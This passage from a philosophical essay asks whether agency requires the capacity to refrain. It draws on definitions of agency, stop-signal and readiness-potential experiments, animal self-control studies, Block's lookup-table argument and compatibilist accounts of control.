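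Someone who denies that the program is an agent can consistently say that the capacity to refrain is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The program would then have to lack something other than this capacity. Perhaps nothing matters to it, or perhaps it has no life outside trading in which it could use the money.

### Rival definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as the view that something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behavior as trying to achieve an objective. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of objectives. A thermostat probably fails this test, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is no improvement on "it switches on at 19.5". A guided missile is a better candidate, at least for a pilot who can't predict its turns but knows where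 it will end up.

An engineer who can predict every turn doesn't need the stance. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need it even to predict human beings. Refraining plays no part in this account. The account also seems to explain when to call something an agent better than it explains what an agent is, because whether people are agents shouldn't depend on who is watching them.

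Kenton and colleagues offer a test that depends less on the observer. Agents, they propose, are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ice is slippery, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

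0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that knew this would head left in order to slide right. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

A thermostat also fails the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. By the same reasoning, a flytrap might be part of an agent that includes natural selection, which is awkward for anyone who cites natural selection as an obvious example of an optimiser that isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*,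 which builds on this definition, considers only the device and doesn't count it as an agent, because it reacts to the current temperature, has no model of outcomes and can't adapt.

A missile with a fixed steering program would presumably fail too, since it would turn away from its target if someone reversed its fins. The trading program that weighs orders would pass in one respect, as long as it keeps updating its estimate of how its orders move prices. The mouse bears most directly on the refraining claim, because it must go left or right and can't stay where it is. On this definition, then, something can be an agent even if it can't refrain from moving.

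Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires learning instead. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behavior must be its own, and Räz thinks the mechanism can become its own only through learning. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition even though its past affects what it does. At 20 degrees its heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling, but the thermostat has learned nothing. A trading program that improved its forecasts from its own trades would come closer to meeting the condition. Räz accepts that newborn babies aren't agents. Räz's artificial example, a model that learns to block an attacker, can replay remembered episodes before one of them triggers a movement. This gives it something like the ability to hold back a response, but Räz doesn't require that ability for agency.

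In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe agency along seven dimensions instead of looking for a dividing line. The dimensions are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. On their account, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva that swims toward light and dodges threats has a little more, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when there is enough dust. They see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited kind.

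On this view, a thermostat scores very low, a missile that predicts its target's path scores somewhat higher, and the program that weighs orders scores higher still. Refraining isn't one of the seven dimensions. The closest is decision-making, defined here as the capacity to select and initiate behavior. One could add an eighth dimension for withholding behavior, but something that scored zero on it could still be an agent because of its other scores. Anyone who accepts this approach has to give up the claim that agency strictly requires the capacity to refrain, though that capacity could still make something more of an agent.

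*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a proposal from September 2026, sets strict requirements. An agent needs perception, intent, constraint and feedback, and it must also appraise its situation by judging what matters. Suppose a personal assistant program receives a warning from its user's workplace and some messages about a school event. The warning normally comes first, but not if the messages say that the user's child is on the way to hospital. Thermostats and simple missiles don't make that kind of judgement. The trading program that weighs orders makes it only if expected profit counts as what matters, and counting it that way seems generous.

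Under the proposal, a system that acts only when told to can still be an agent. The ability to decide whether to act, including by holding back, goes beyond the minimum. So even a definition that strongly emphasizes restraint doesn't make it a condition of agency. The definition does require constraint, but a constraint can limit what a system may do without giving it a choice.

### Is a filter just a simple optimiser?

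Someone who thinks agency is optimisation can reply that holding back is optimisation too. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisers. A selection process tries out many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and can't go back and try another. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. A filter is a weak optimiser because it does this only once, while natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the process.

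Yudkowsky's measure makes the comparison exact. A filter that keeps only the better half of its candidates guarantees 1 bit of optimisation. Ten such filters in a row guarantee an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the candidates, which is 10 bits. If a person who thinks before speaking is filtering her words this way, it seems odd to say that she has something no amount of optimisation could replace.

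This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that having a filter separates agents from mere optimisers. Sorting good candidates from bad ones is optimising, whether a flytrap or a person does it. But a sieve also sorts, and it doesn't refrain from anything. The stones it keeps back would have fallen through a larger hole, but their falling wouldn't have been something the sieve did. When a guest keeps a joke to herself, she rejects something she would have done and accepts doing nothing instead.

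She also has only one evening, and she can't take the joke back once she has told it. A selection process can try a candidate, discard it and try another. Her speaking is therefore control, and she selects only among jokes she imagines telling. Demski describes the same structure in chess programs, which search through many possible moves to make one real move. Demski calls search inside a controller the best method we know for building powerful controllers. The program that weighs orders is also built this way. Demski is unsure how deep the distinction between selection and control goes, and suggests it may separate ways of analysing things more than kinds of thing.

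A defender of the optimisation view can accept all this and say that agents are a special kind of optimiser: controllers that select among their own possible actions, including doing nothing. That position is reasonable, and it is compatible with the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain. But its defender can't also say that bits measure how close something is to being an agent, because a sieve that picks out the best of four stones scores 2 bits, and so does a guest who picks the best of four things to do, one of which is to keep quiet.

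The case of the bad chess player further weakens the connection between refraining and scoring bits. The pawn she decided not to take may have been safe, and taking it may have been the best move on the board. In that case she filtered out the best move and played a mediocre one, so she would have scored more bits by acting on her first impulse, even though she did refrain from taking the pawn.

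## How brains stop an action, and which animals can

A chess player who pulls back her hand has to cancel a movement that her brain is already producing. Watching her isn't enough to time this, because if she cancels early enough there is nothing to see. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to estimate how long cancelling takes.

### A race between going and stopping

In a typical stop-signal task, an arrow appears on a screen and the participant presses the matching key as quickly as she can. On some trials, a stop signal such as a tone follows the arrow after a short delay, and she has to try not to press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving the signal on only a quarter of trials, because people tend to start waiting for it when they expect it frequently.

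Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the standard model of this task in 1984. The arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and the two race. If the go process finishes first, the response escapes. In the simplest version, which Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, set out, the stopping time is constant and

P(respond) = P(go time < stop-signal delay + stopping time).

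Suppose a participant's median go time is 450 ms, and she fails to stop half the time when the stop signal comes 230 ms after the arrow. Half of her go processes must then finish before the stop process does, so the stop process finishes about 450 ms after the arrow. It started at 230 ms, so stopping takes her about 450 - 230 = 220 ms.

The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failed one, to find the delay at which people fail to stop half the time. If the proportion isn't exactly half, the calculation changes slightly. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, someone responds on 45% of stop trials and has completed 200 go trials. Her stopping time is her 90th fastest go time (45% of 200) minus the average delay.

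The model also predicts how often she will fail to stop at other delays. If her go times follow a bell curve with a mean of 450 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, she will fail about 16% of the time at a delay of 130 ms and about 84% of the time at 330 ms.

If she becomes more cautious and takes 50 ms longer over every go response, only about 31% of her responses escape at a delay of 230 ms. Her stop process is no faster than before, even though she seems to have more self-control. Similarly, someone who seldom blurts things out may be slower than other people to start speaking, rather than quicker to stop herself.

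A participant who stops in time has refrained from pressing, because she could have pressed, was about to, and had chosen to obey the signal. Like the walker who sees a snake, she doesn't need to decide again at that moment. When she fails to stop, she has made the same choice but presses anyway, so refraining requires that the choice take effect in time. Her reasons aren't part of the model's explanation of this kind of failure. They mattered earlier, when she agreed to follow the instructions.

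### Problems with the model

The model assumes that the go process takes as long on trials with a stop signal as on trials without one. If so, responses that occur despite a stop signal should be faster than average, because the stop process cancels the slow ones.

Bissett, Jones and colleagues checked this in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021), using data from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. When the signal came less than 200 ms after the arrow, escaped responses were on average slower than the go responses on the trials just before them. The signal had apparently slowed the go process without stopping it. Only six conditions showed a statistically significant effect on their own, but the pooled data from all 25 showed it clearly. About half of the stop trials had delays this short, and leaving them out reduced the estimated stopping time in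 24 of the 25 conditions.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* describes four checks that found no sign of it in a simple arrow task. According to *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, 524 (6.2%) of 8,464 children in a large American study had escaped responses that were slower on average than their go responses. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, a 2026 study in which people compared numbers, the violations seemed more frequent when the comparison was hard. The two processes may interfere with each other mainly when the go task takes some thought.

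People also sometimes fail to stop because they don't notice the signal. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, review evidence that the stop process in children with ADHD is typically as fast as in other children but more variable, which suggests lapses of attention. They also point out that the stopping time is an estimate that depends on a model, and that a person's score on one day poorly predicts her score on another.

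Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording the muscles. On some successful stop trials, the finger muscles begin to contract and then relax before the key goes down. Weber and colleagues report that in healthy young adults, the relaxation typically begins about 160 ms after the stop signal. So we can be fairly confident that people can stop a simple movement in about a fifth of a second, but much less confident that a person's stopping time measures their self-control.

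### Holding back when options conflict

Stopping at a tone is a special case. More often, a person has to hold back because two responses compete and she needs time to choose between them. The subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, seems to help with this.

Many models of choice assume that evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate. Suppose each clue a person receives points to the better of two options 60% of the time, and she chooses as soon as one option is ahead by two clues. She will be right about 69% of the time and need about 4 clues on average. If she waits for a lead of four, she will be right about 84% of the time but need about 13 clues.

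Michael Frank and colleagues proposed in "Hold your horses" (2007) that the subthalamic nucleus raises the threshold for acting when options conflict. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* explains that, on this theory, the nucleus acts as a brake when the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, signals conflict. Moolchand, Jones and Frank write in *Towards a computational account of theta band (4–8 Hz) power modulation* (2018) that this braking gives the prefrontal cortex time to resolve the conflict.

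Some of the evidence comes from patients with electrodes in the nucleus to treat Parkinson's disease. People normally take longer to choose between two nearly equal options than between a good one and a bad one. When the electrodes were on, the patients chose faster between nearly equal options. But according to *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, they didn't make a larger share of bad choices overall. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the nucleus makes people wait than that waiting helped these patients choose well.

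The subthalamic nucleus probably does more than one thing. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, studied choices without conflict, time pressure or reward. People lower their threshold for deciding as such a choice takes longer, and stimulating the nucleus didn't affect this. Yang (2024), in *Unraveling the enigmatic role of the subthalamic nucleus*, a commentary on recordings from monkeys, reports that different groups of neurons in the nucleus fit three different hypotheses about its role in decisions.

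Stopping may also happen in two stages. In the "pause then cancel" model, which Weber and colleagues discuss, any event that captures attention briefly suppresses movement in general, and a slower process then cancels or changes the particular movement. Recordings from muscles mostly suggest a single process, but the question is still open. If the model is right, someone could hesitate at a loud noise without refraining from anything.

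The higher threshold likewise holds back the response, but it doesn't rank the options, and nobody chooses to raise it. It is much like the automatic pause that Walsh and Lennon find in Malebranche and Locke, in which conflict itself makes a person stop and look further.

### Stopping without a signal

In the stop-signal task, the experimenter chooses when to signal people to stop. The woman in the waiting room stopped without a signal, and self-initiated stopping like hers is much harder to study.

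In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they liked, and note when they felt the urge to do so. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that, on average, people placed the urge about 200 ms before the movement, but a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began about 550 ms before it. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement in the remaining time. Later experimenters could test the timing part of this claim, whatever it implies about free will.

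In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) scanned people's brains while they prepared to press a key and sometimes chose to cancel at the last moment. An area in the middle of the frontal lobes was more active when people cancelled than when they pressed. Participants with stronger activity in this area cancelled more often, according to Science 2.0's *the fronto median cortex and checking impulsive behavior*. The area's location is consistent with the behavior of Lhermitte's patients, whose frontal lobe damage left them using whatever he put in front of them.

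Such experiments are hard to interpret because a cancelled press looks the same as one that was never prepared. Brass and Haggard partly addressed this by showing that areas involved in planning movements were more active, both when people pressed and when they cancelled, than in a condition in which people prepared nothing. But the area they identified may not be the brain's general center for holding back. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, used a different task in which people chose for themselves whether to act or hold back. According to *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, experiments of this kind point to a wider network that includes parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex.

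Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, asked whether earlier brain activity also influences the decision to hold back. They analyzed the brain activity of 13 people, who each completed 560 trials. On 160 of these, a colored circle was the cue to choose freely between pressing a key at once and pressing it after the shortest possible delay. Before the circle appeared, a brain wave associated with preparation was larger on average when people then chose to press at once than when they chose to wait. There was no such difference when the circle signaled which to do.

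This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The participants always pressed the key, so at most they refrained from pressing it immediately. The researchers also counted the slower half of each person's free choices as cases of holding back, although some may have been slow for other reasons. They tested three 50 ms periods before the circle, and the difference between quick and slow free choices was statistically significant in only one, without correction for multiple tests. A difference between averages also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a particular choice. Filevich and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small, though they argue that a gap of about 600 ms between quick and slow presses is too large for wandering attention to explain.

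Still, it would be surprising if they were wrong in general. A person's decision to hold back presumably depends on the state of her brain beforehand, as her other decisions do.

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people can cancel a movement once the readiness potential has begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point for pressing while a light was green and lost one for pressing after it had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained the computer to detect the readiness potential and turn the light red in response.

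People had beaten the computer on about two trials in three, and now beat it on only one in three. But they rarely moved if the light had turned red more than 200 ms before the movement would have begun. If it turned red later than that, they couldn't help starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before reaching the button.

To check whether people who didn't move had really been about to, or the computer had been wrong, the researchers had it record its predictions on 40% of the later trials without changing the light. On many of those trials, it predicted a movement more than 200 ms in advance, and the movement then happened. So on at least some of the trials when the light did turn red that early, people had probably been preparing to move and cancelled.

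The readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving. But a red light prompted the participants to stop, so the experiment doesn't show that people can veto a movement on their own initiative.

The 200 ms limit may reflect how slowly the stop process works rather than a moment at which the brain becomes committed. If stopping takes about 200 ms, as the race model suggests, people will fail to stop when they have less warning than that. Matzke and colleagues report that any part of a response that truly can't be stopped is very brief and comes very late. In an earlier experiment, discussed in *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that the last chance to cancel came about 130 ms before movement.

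More recent work has mostly made researchers more careful about interpreting the readiness potential. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which it appeared before arbitrary choices but apparently not before more deliberate ones. In *Probing for intentions: The early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation*, a 2025 study, 24 students pressed a key whenever they liked unless a tone signalled them to stop, in which case they reported whether they had already been preparing to press. The early part of the readiness potential didn't match their reported awareness. *Free will beyond confusion*, a 2026 review, accepts that the brain can initiate a movement without carrying it out.

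None of these experiments gave people much reason to hold back. Participants cancelled a key press because they saw a red light or because they had been told to cancel some of the time. The woman in the waiting room stayed silent because of what she thought would happen if she answered. She probably used some of the same brain mechanisms to stop herself, but we can learn little from these experiments about how her judgement activated them.

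### Which animals can hold back?

Monkeys, rats and mice can also learn versions of the stop-signal task, so the ability to cancel a response isn't unique to humans. Researchers use simpler tests to compare more species.

Evan MacLean and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2014, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food, but hits the wall of the tube if it reaches straight for it. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it searches the old place.

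Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success best. Social group size predicted little. But the sample included few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes on the cylinder task despite their much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results from a small songbird. Brain size may matter among primates, but a large brain doesn't seem to be a general requirement.

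The cylinder task may also measure the wrong thing. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* concludes that the size of the apparatus matters, not the size of the brain. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises a similar doubt about parrots, which are very good at waiting for a better reward. An animal that bumps into the tube might have failed to hold back, or might not have understood that something transparent can be solid.

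A stronger claim is that only monkeys, apes and humans can inhibit a response they are strongly inclined to make. In a reanalysis of the A-not-B results, *Self-control has a social role in primates* finds that only this group did better than chance. However, the test appears to have included just three species of bird and one of rodent, so their failure to beat chance shows very little. The claim also fits poorly with evidence that rats and mice can stop an action at a signal.

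Tests of delayed gratification come closer to testing refraining than the cylinder task, in which reaching straight for the food gains nothing and the animal only has to replace a useless movement with a useful one. In a delay test, the animal has to leave alone a small reward it could take now to get a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* lists great apes, corvids (the crow family) and parrots among the animals that wait longest. In a 2021 experiment by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues, cuttlefish waited up to about two minutes for a food they preferred.

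An animal that scores low on a test of waiting may still be able to wait. In 2007, Alexandra Rosati and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two pieces of food at once and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited on 72% of trials, while people given a similar choice with their favorite snacks waited on only 19%. Presumably the people could have waited two minutes but didn't think four more snacks were worth it.

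The tests therefore probably don't measure a single capacity. Hitting a transparent tube, searching in the wrong place and taking a small reward early are different mistakes that can have different causes. Weber and colleagues report that even in humans, the brain activity involved in cancelling a response only partly overlaps with the activity involved in not starting one. An animal could be good at one kind of holding back and poor at another, so whether a species "has self-control" may have no single answer.

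### Tomasello's levels of agency

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives inhibition a place in a broader theory. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he argues that agency depends on how an animal controls its behavior, and that four main forms of it evolved on the way to humans:

- Goal-directed agents, such as lizards, pursue a goal and check whether they are achieving it. Their basic decision is whether to go ahead or not.
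- Intentional agents, such as squirrels, have an additional "executive" level of control. They can imagine more than one possible action, choose between them before acting, and hold back one response in favor of another.
- Rational agents, such as great apes, can also monitor their own decision-making and understand some of the causes at work in a situation.
- Socially normative agents, meaning humans, also regulate what they do by shared goals and standards.

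Simple creatures such as the nematode worm rank below all four. The worm moves and responds to its surroundings, but in Tomasello's view it doesn't direct its behavior toward goals as an agent does.

This order fits the parts of a filter fairly well. A lizard can strike at an insect or not, so its verdict can go either way. A squirrel also has options and can predict their results to some extent. A great ape has a rudimentary ability to examine how it decides, and humans have standards that they can discuss.

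Tomasello's theory gives some support to the claim that agents need a filter, since even the lowest level includes a decision about whether to go ahead. It gives less support to the claim that agents must be able to refrain. To refrain with a filter, an agent must have doing nothing as one of its options, and Tomasello places the ability to compare options only at the second level. If that is right, lizards are agents that may not be able to refrain.

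A defender of the refraining claim could answer that a lizard's decision not to strike is already a choice, even if the lizard doesn't imagine two alternatives. Suppose a lizard is about to strike at an insect when a hawk's shadow passes, and it keeps still. It may have given up the insect to avoid the hawk, or fear may have shut down the strike, as a coughing fit might stop someone from answering an insult. We couldn't tell which had happened from how fast it stopped. If the lizard keeps still more readily when the insect is small or the hawk is close, that would suggest it weighs the meal against the danger. But a fixed rule tuned by natural selection could produce the same pattern, so we would also have to see whether the lizard adjusts when the rule no longer works, for example by learning to ignore a shadow that never brings a hawk.

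## The objection that a pause is only another mechanism

When the woman in the waiting room keeps quiet, her brain presumably relies on parts as mechanical as an air conditioner's timer, though it has far more of them. A sceptic may conclude that holding back is just one of many mechanisms between a creature's stimuli and its behaviour, so it can't be what makes the creature an agent.

There are at least three arguments for this conclusion. The argument from redescription is that a table of responses could replace the filter. The argument from causation is that earlier events fix what the filter does. The argument from arbitrariness is that only our interests make one part of a mechanism "the filter". They count against different claims about agency, and someone who rejects one may still have to accept another.

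### A table that holds back

The argument from redescription goes like this:

1. Anything that filters its responses turns inputs and memories into outputs, and "do nothing" is one of the outputs.
2. A table could list the right output for every combination of input and memory.
3. A machine that looked up its outputs in the table would do exactly what the filtering system does, without weighing anything.
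4. Whether something is an agent depends only on what it does and would do.
5. So an agent doesn't need a filter.

A table with two rows could reproduce the choice of a dinner guest who tells her joke only if her host looks cheerful. If she checked thirty times whether her host looked cheerful, and her choice depended on all the results, the table would need over a billion rows.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a much larger table. Suppose programmers record every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and repeats the process. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence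 of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He argues that a robot could work the same way, since a creature's senses can distinguish only finitely many things in a finite time.

The first three premises fit Block's machine well, but he designed it to refute the claim that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly, which is much like the fourth premise. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't infer anything about his own intelligence from them.

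A similar point applies to refraining. Suppose the recorded conversations include silences, and the machine types nothing when somebody insults it. In one version, the programmers store a single response to each remark, so the machine has no retort to hold back. If anyone refrained, it was a programmer who thought of a retort and left it out. In the version that picks at random, a retort may also be stored, but it goes unused only by chance.

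Someone who accepts the fourth premise can insist that the table is an agent, but then she has little reason to deny that it refrains, since it stays silent whenever a person would. The argument therefore doesn't give an example of an agent that can't refrain. At most, it shows that an agent could refrain without a filter, which counts against the filter claim and the deliberation claim but not the refraining claim.

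An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that a counterexample to a claim about the nature of intelligence need only be possible in principle. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the other side and introduces a paper called "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

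The size of such a table matters more if the claim is about actual creatures. The table would be impossibly large, which was already a practical reason to expect forecasts. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, thinks this also explains why animals evolved the ability to deliberate. But anyone who excludes the table because of its size is already judging it by what happens inside it. Block makes the same point against adding a limit on computing resources to the definition of intelligence.

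*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on different grounds, holding that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. If that is right, the table doesn't match an intelligent speaker, and the third premise is doubtful.

### What the table lacks

If inner organization matters, we need to know which kind. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory, and someone who knew how it worked could recover its input from its output, apart from noise. A Class II system may have memory and can change information irreversibly, but it always does so by the same rule. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems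 can be agents, though they don't think being in Class III is enough.

Block's machine keeps track of the conversation, but its rule never changes, so it seems to belong in Class II. A trading program that revises its estimates as it trades would reach Class III. The condition for Class III doesn't include holding back, so a creature could presumably meet it without being able to refrain from anything.

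The boundary between Class II and Class III is also less firm than it looks. Suppose a program decides how much to buy by multiplying each price by a number, and adjusts that number after each trade. We can say that its rule changes, or we can count the number as part of its memory and say that one fixed rule takes in a price and a number and produces an order and a new number. Described the second way, the program is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues' own examples of Class I and Class II are hard to tell apart too. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off.

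Comparison seems a better candidate for what the table lacks. Nothing in the table ranks answering against keeping quiet. The trading program ranks its options when it weighs orders, even before it has learned anything. The woman in the waiting room does too, though she may learn nothing during the minute she stays quiet.

### One more link in the chain

The argument from causation allows that filters differ from tables:

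1. What a filter does with a response depends on the filter's state and on what reaches it.
2. Earlier events fix both.
3. If earlier events fix what a part does, the part only passes control along and adds none of its own.
4. So a filter adds a step to the chain of causes, but no new kind of control.

Unlike Edwards's regress, this argument doesn't assume that every pause must result from a further choice. The second premise gets some support from the experiment in which brain activity before a cue differed, on average, according to whether people then pressed a key at once or waited. This suggests earlier activity influences whether people hold back, but doesn't show that it determines whether they do.

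The third premise looks weaker. A car's brakes do only what earlier events make them do, but they still make the car more controllable. The sceptic can answer that brakes give control to a driver, and that the brain has no driver inside it. So a compatibilist has to explain how a mechanism can give control to the person it belongs to.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that the mechanism must be the person's own and responsive to reasons. To test for responsiveness, we keep the mechanism the same and ask whether different reasons would have changed the behavior. The woman kept quiet because she thought a quarrel with a drunk wasn't worth it. If he had been tormenting a child, the same kind of thinking might well have led her to speak. A coughing fit fails the test because it would have silenced her whatever he was doing. The test doesn't require determinism to be false, since it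 compares situations in which the person has different reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to recognize reasons in an intelligible pattern, but it only has to act on one good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation. Alfred Mele challenges this with the example of an agoraphobic man who hasn't left his house for years. The man sees that he has good reason to go to his daughter's wedding next door, but he still stays at home. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so the mechanism that keeps him indoors seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirements.

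Fischer and Ravizza defend their low bar by saying that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. That is hard to believe of the agoraphobic man. It seems more plausible that mechanisms respond to reasons to different degrees, and that his responds very little.

Reasons-responsiveness explains how a filter could give someone control, but it does less to support the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain. Fischer and Ravizza think a person can have this kind of control without being able to do otherwise. Frankfurt's Jones has it, because Black's device plays no part in the mechanism that actually leads Jones to act. So one can accept their whole account and still deny that an agent must be able to refrain.

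### Alternatives at the level of people

List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, accepts that free will requires alternatives and argues that people can have them even if physics is deterministic. His argument depends on the fact that many different physical states can amount to the same psychological state. A small example shows how this works:

| Physical state | Psychological state | What happens next |
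|---|---|---|
| a | Insulted, with a retort ready | She answers |
| b | Insulted, with a retort ready | She keeps quiet |
| c | Insulted, with a retort ready | She keeps quiet |

The psychological state can be followed by two different states, even though each physical state can be followed by only one. The same is true in List's own model, which follows a system through six moments. He concludes that the world can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. He thinks we should judge what a person can do at the level psychology and economics use to describe people, and at that level she can answer or keep quiet.

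A natural objection is that the psychological description merely omits the detail that determines what happens next. List replies that a level is indeterministic if its own states don't fix what follows, and that this remains true however much detail lies underneath. He adds that there may be no bottom level to appeal to. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

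But this kind of branching is easy to find. A thermostat's heater may be on or off between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, so a description of the temperature alone leaves both states possible, yet nobody thinks the thermostat therefore has a choice.

List has an answer, because he distinguishes options from random outcomes and also requires goals and mental causes. His evidence that people have options is that we can't explain what they do without supposing so. In his example, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. It would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms what the two trips have in common, but easy to say that each driver understood where he wanted to go and decided to take him there. He argues that if our best explanations require something compatible with the rest of science, we are entitled, at least for now, to think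 it is real.

So explanatory success supports the alternatives List describes more than branching does. These alternatives are enough for a compatibilist version of the refraining claim but not for Steward, although List says that he and Steward reach a similar conclusion about agency and indeterminism. She wants the woman to be able to bring about either outcome with her brain in exactly the state it was in, but each row of the table allows only one.

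### Two explanations of one action

Another reply to the argument from causation is that a causal explanation of behavior doesn't compete with an explanation by reasons. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines an action as behavior that can be explained both ways. A hiccup has only a physical explanation. If someone holds her breath to stop her hiccups, her nervous system explains this too, but so does the fact that she had heard it might work. Hooker thinks mosquitoes aren't agents because it is never reasonable to explain what they do by reasons they considered.

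In one of Hooker's examples, a household robot refrains from washing the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusting and a mechanic told it to avoid water. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, she can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

But conversation alone is weak evidence, because Block's machine could produce the same remarks about rust from a recording. The robot's reason explains why it left the dishes alone only if the reason made a difference, meaning that the robot would have washed them if the mechanic had applied a rustproof coating. This is Fischer and Ravizza's test again, and the idea of two explanations seems to need it.

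Hooker's standard for a reason is also very demanding in one way. He holds that someone who lies merely for convenience has incoherent reasons, because the lie wouldn't work if everyone with those reasons lied. He concludes that the lie is not an action at all. This view is much less plausible than the claim that actions have two explanations, and doesn't follow from that claim.

Even without that claim, Hooker's view supports the deliberation claim better than the refraining claim. He requires an agent to be capable of behavior that comes from considering reasons, but he doesn't require that it could have done otherwise. He is willing to give up the idea of responsibility if it depends on the ability to do otherwise.

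### Leaving the verdict open

Incompatibilists can instead reject the premise that earlier events fix the filter's output. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the present state of the world isn't precise enough to fix the future. An exact position would typically need infinitely many digits with no pattern. They argue that no finite region of space can hold that much information, so a thing's position is definite only to a certain number of digits. In chaotic systems, tiny differences grow into large ones. They cite simulations of three black holes whose paths depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they take to be the smallest possible division of space. They think brains are chaotic too.

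List is more cautious about physics. He notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and that physicists have not yet reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity.

If the verdict is open, however, it might be a matter of luck. Peter van Inwagen imagines that Jane chooses a holiday in Hawaii over one in Colorado, and that God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her decision. As the replays continue, the share in which she chooses Hawaii settles near some value. Van Inwagen thinks that after watching 726 replays, we would be convinced that the outcome of the next one is simply a matter of chance.

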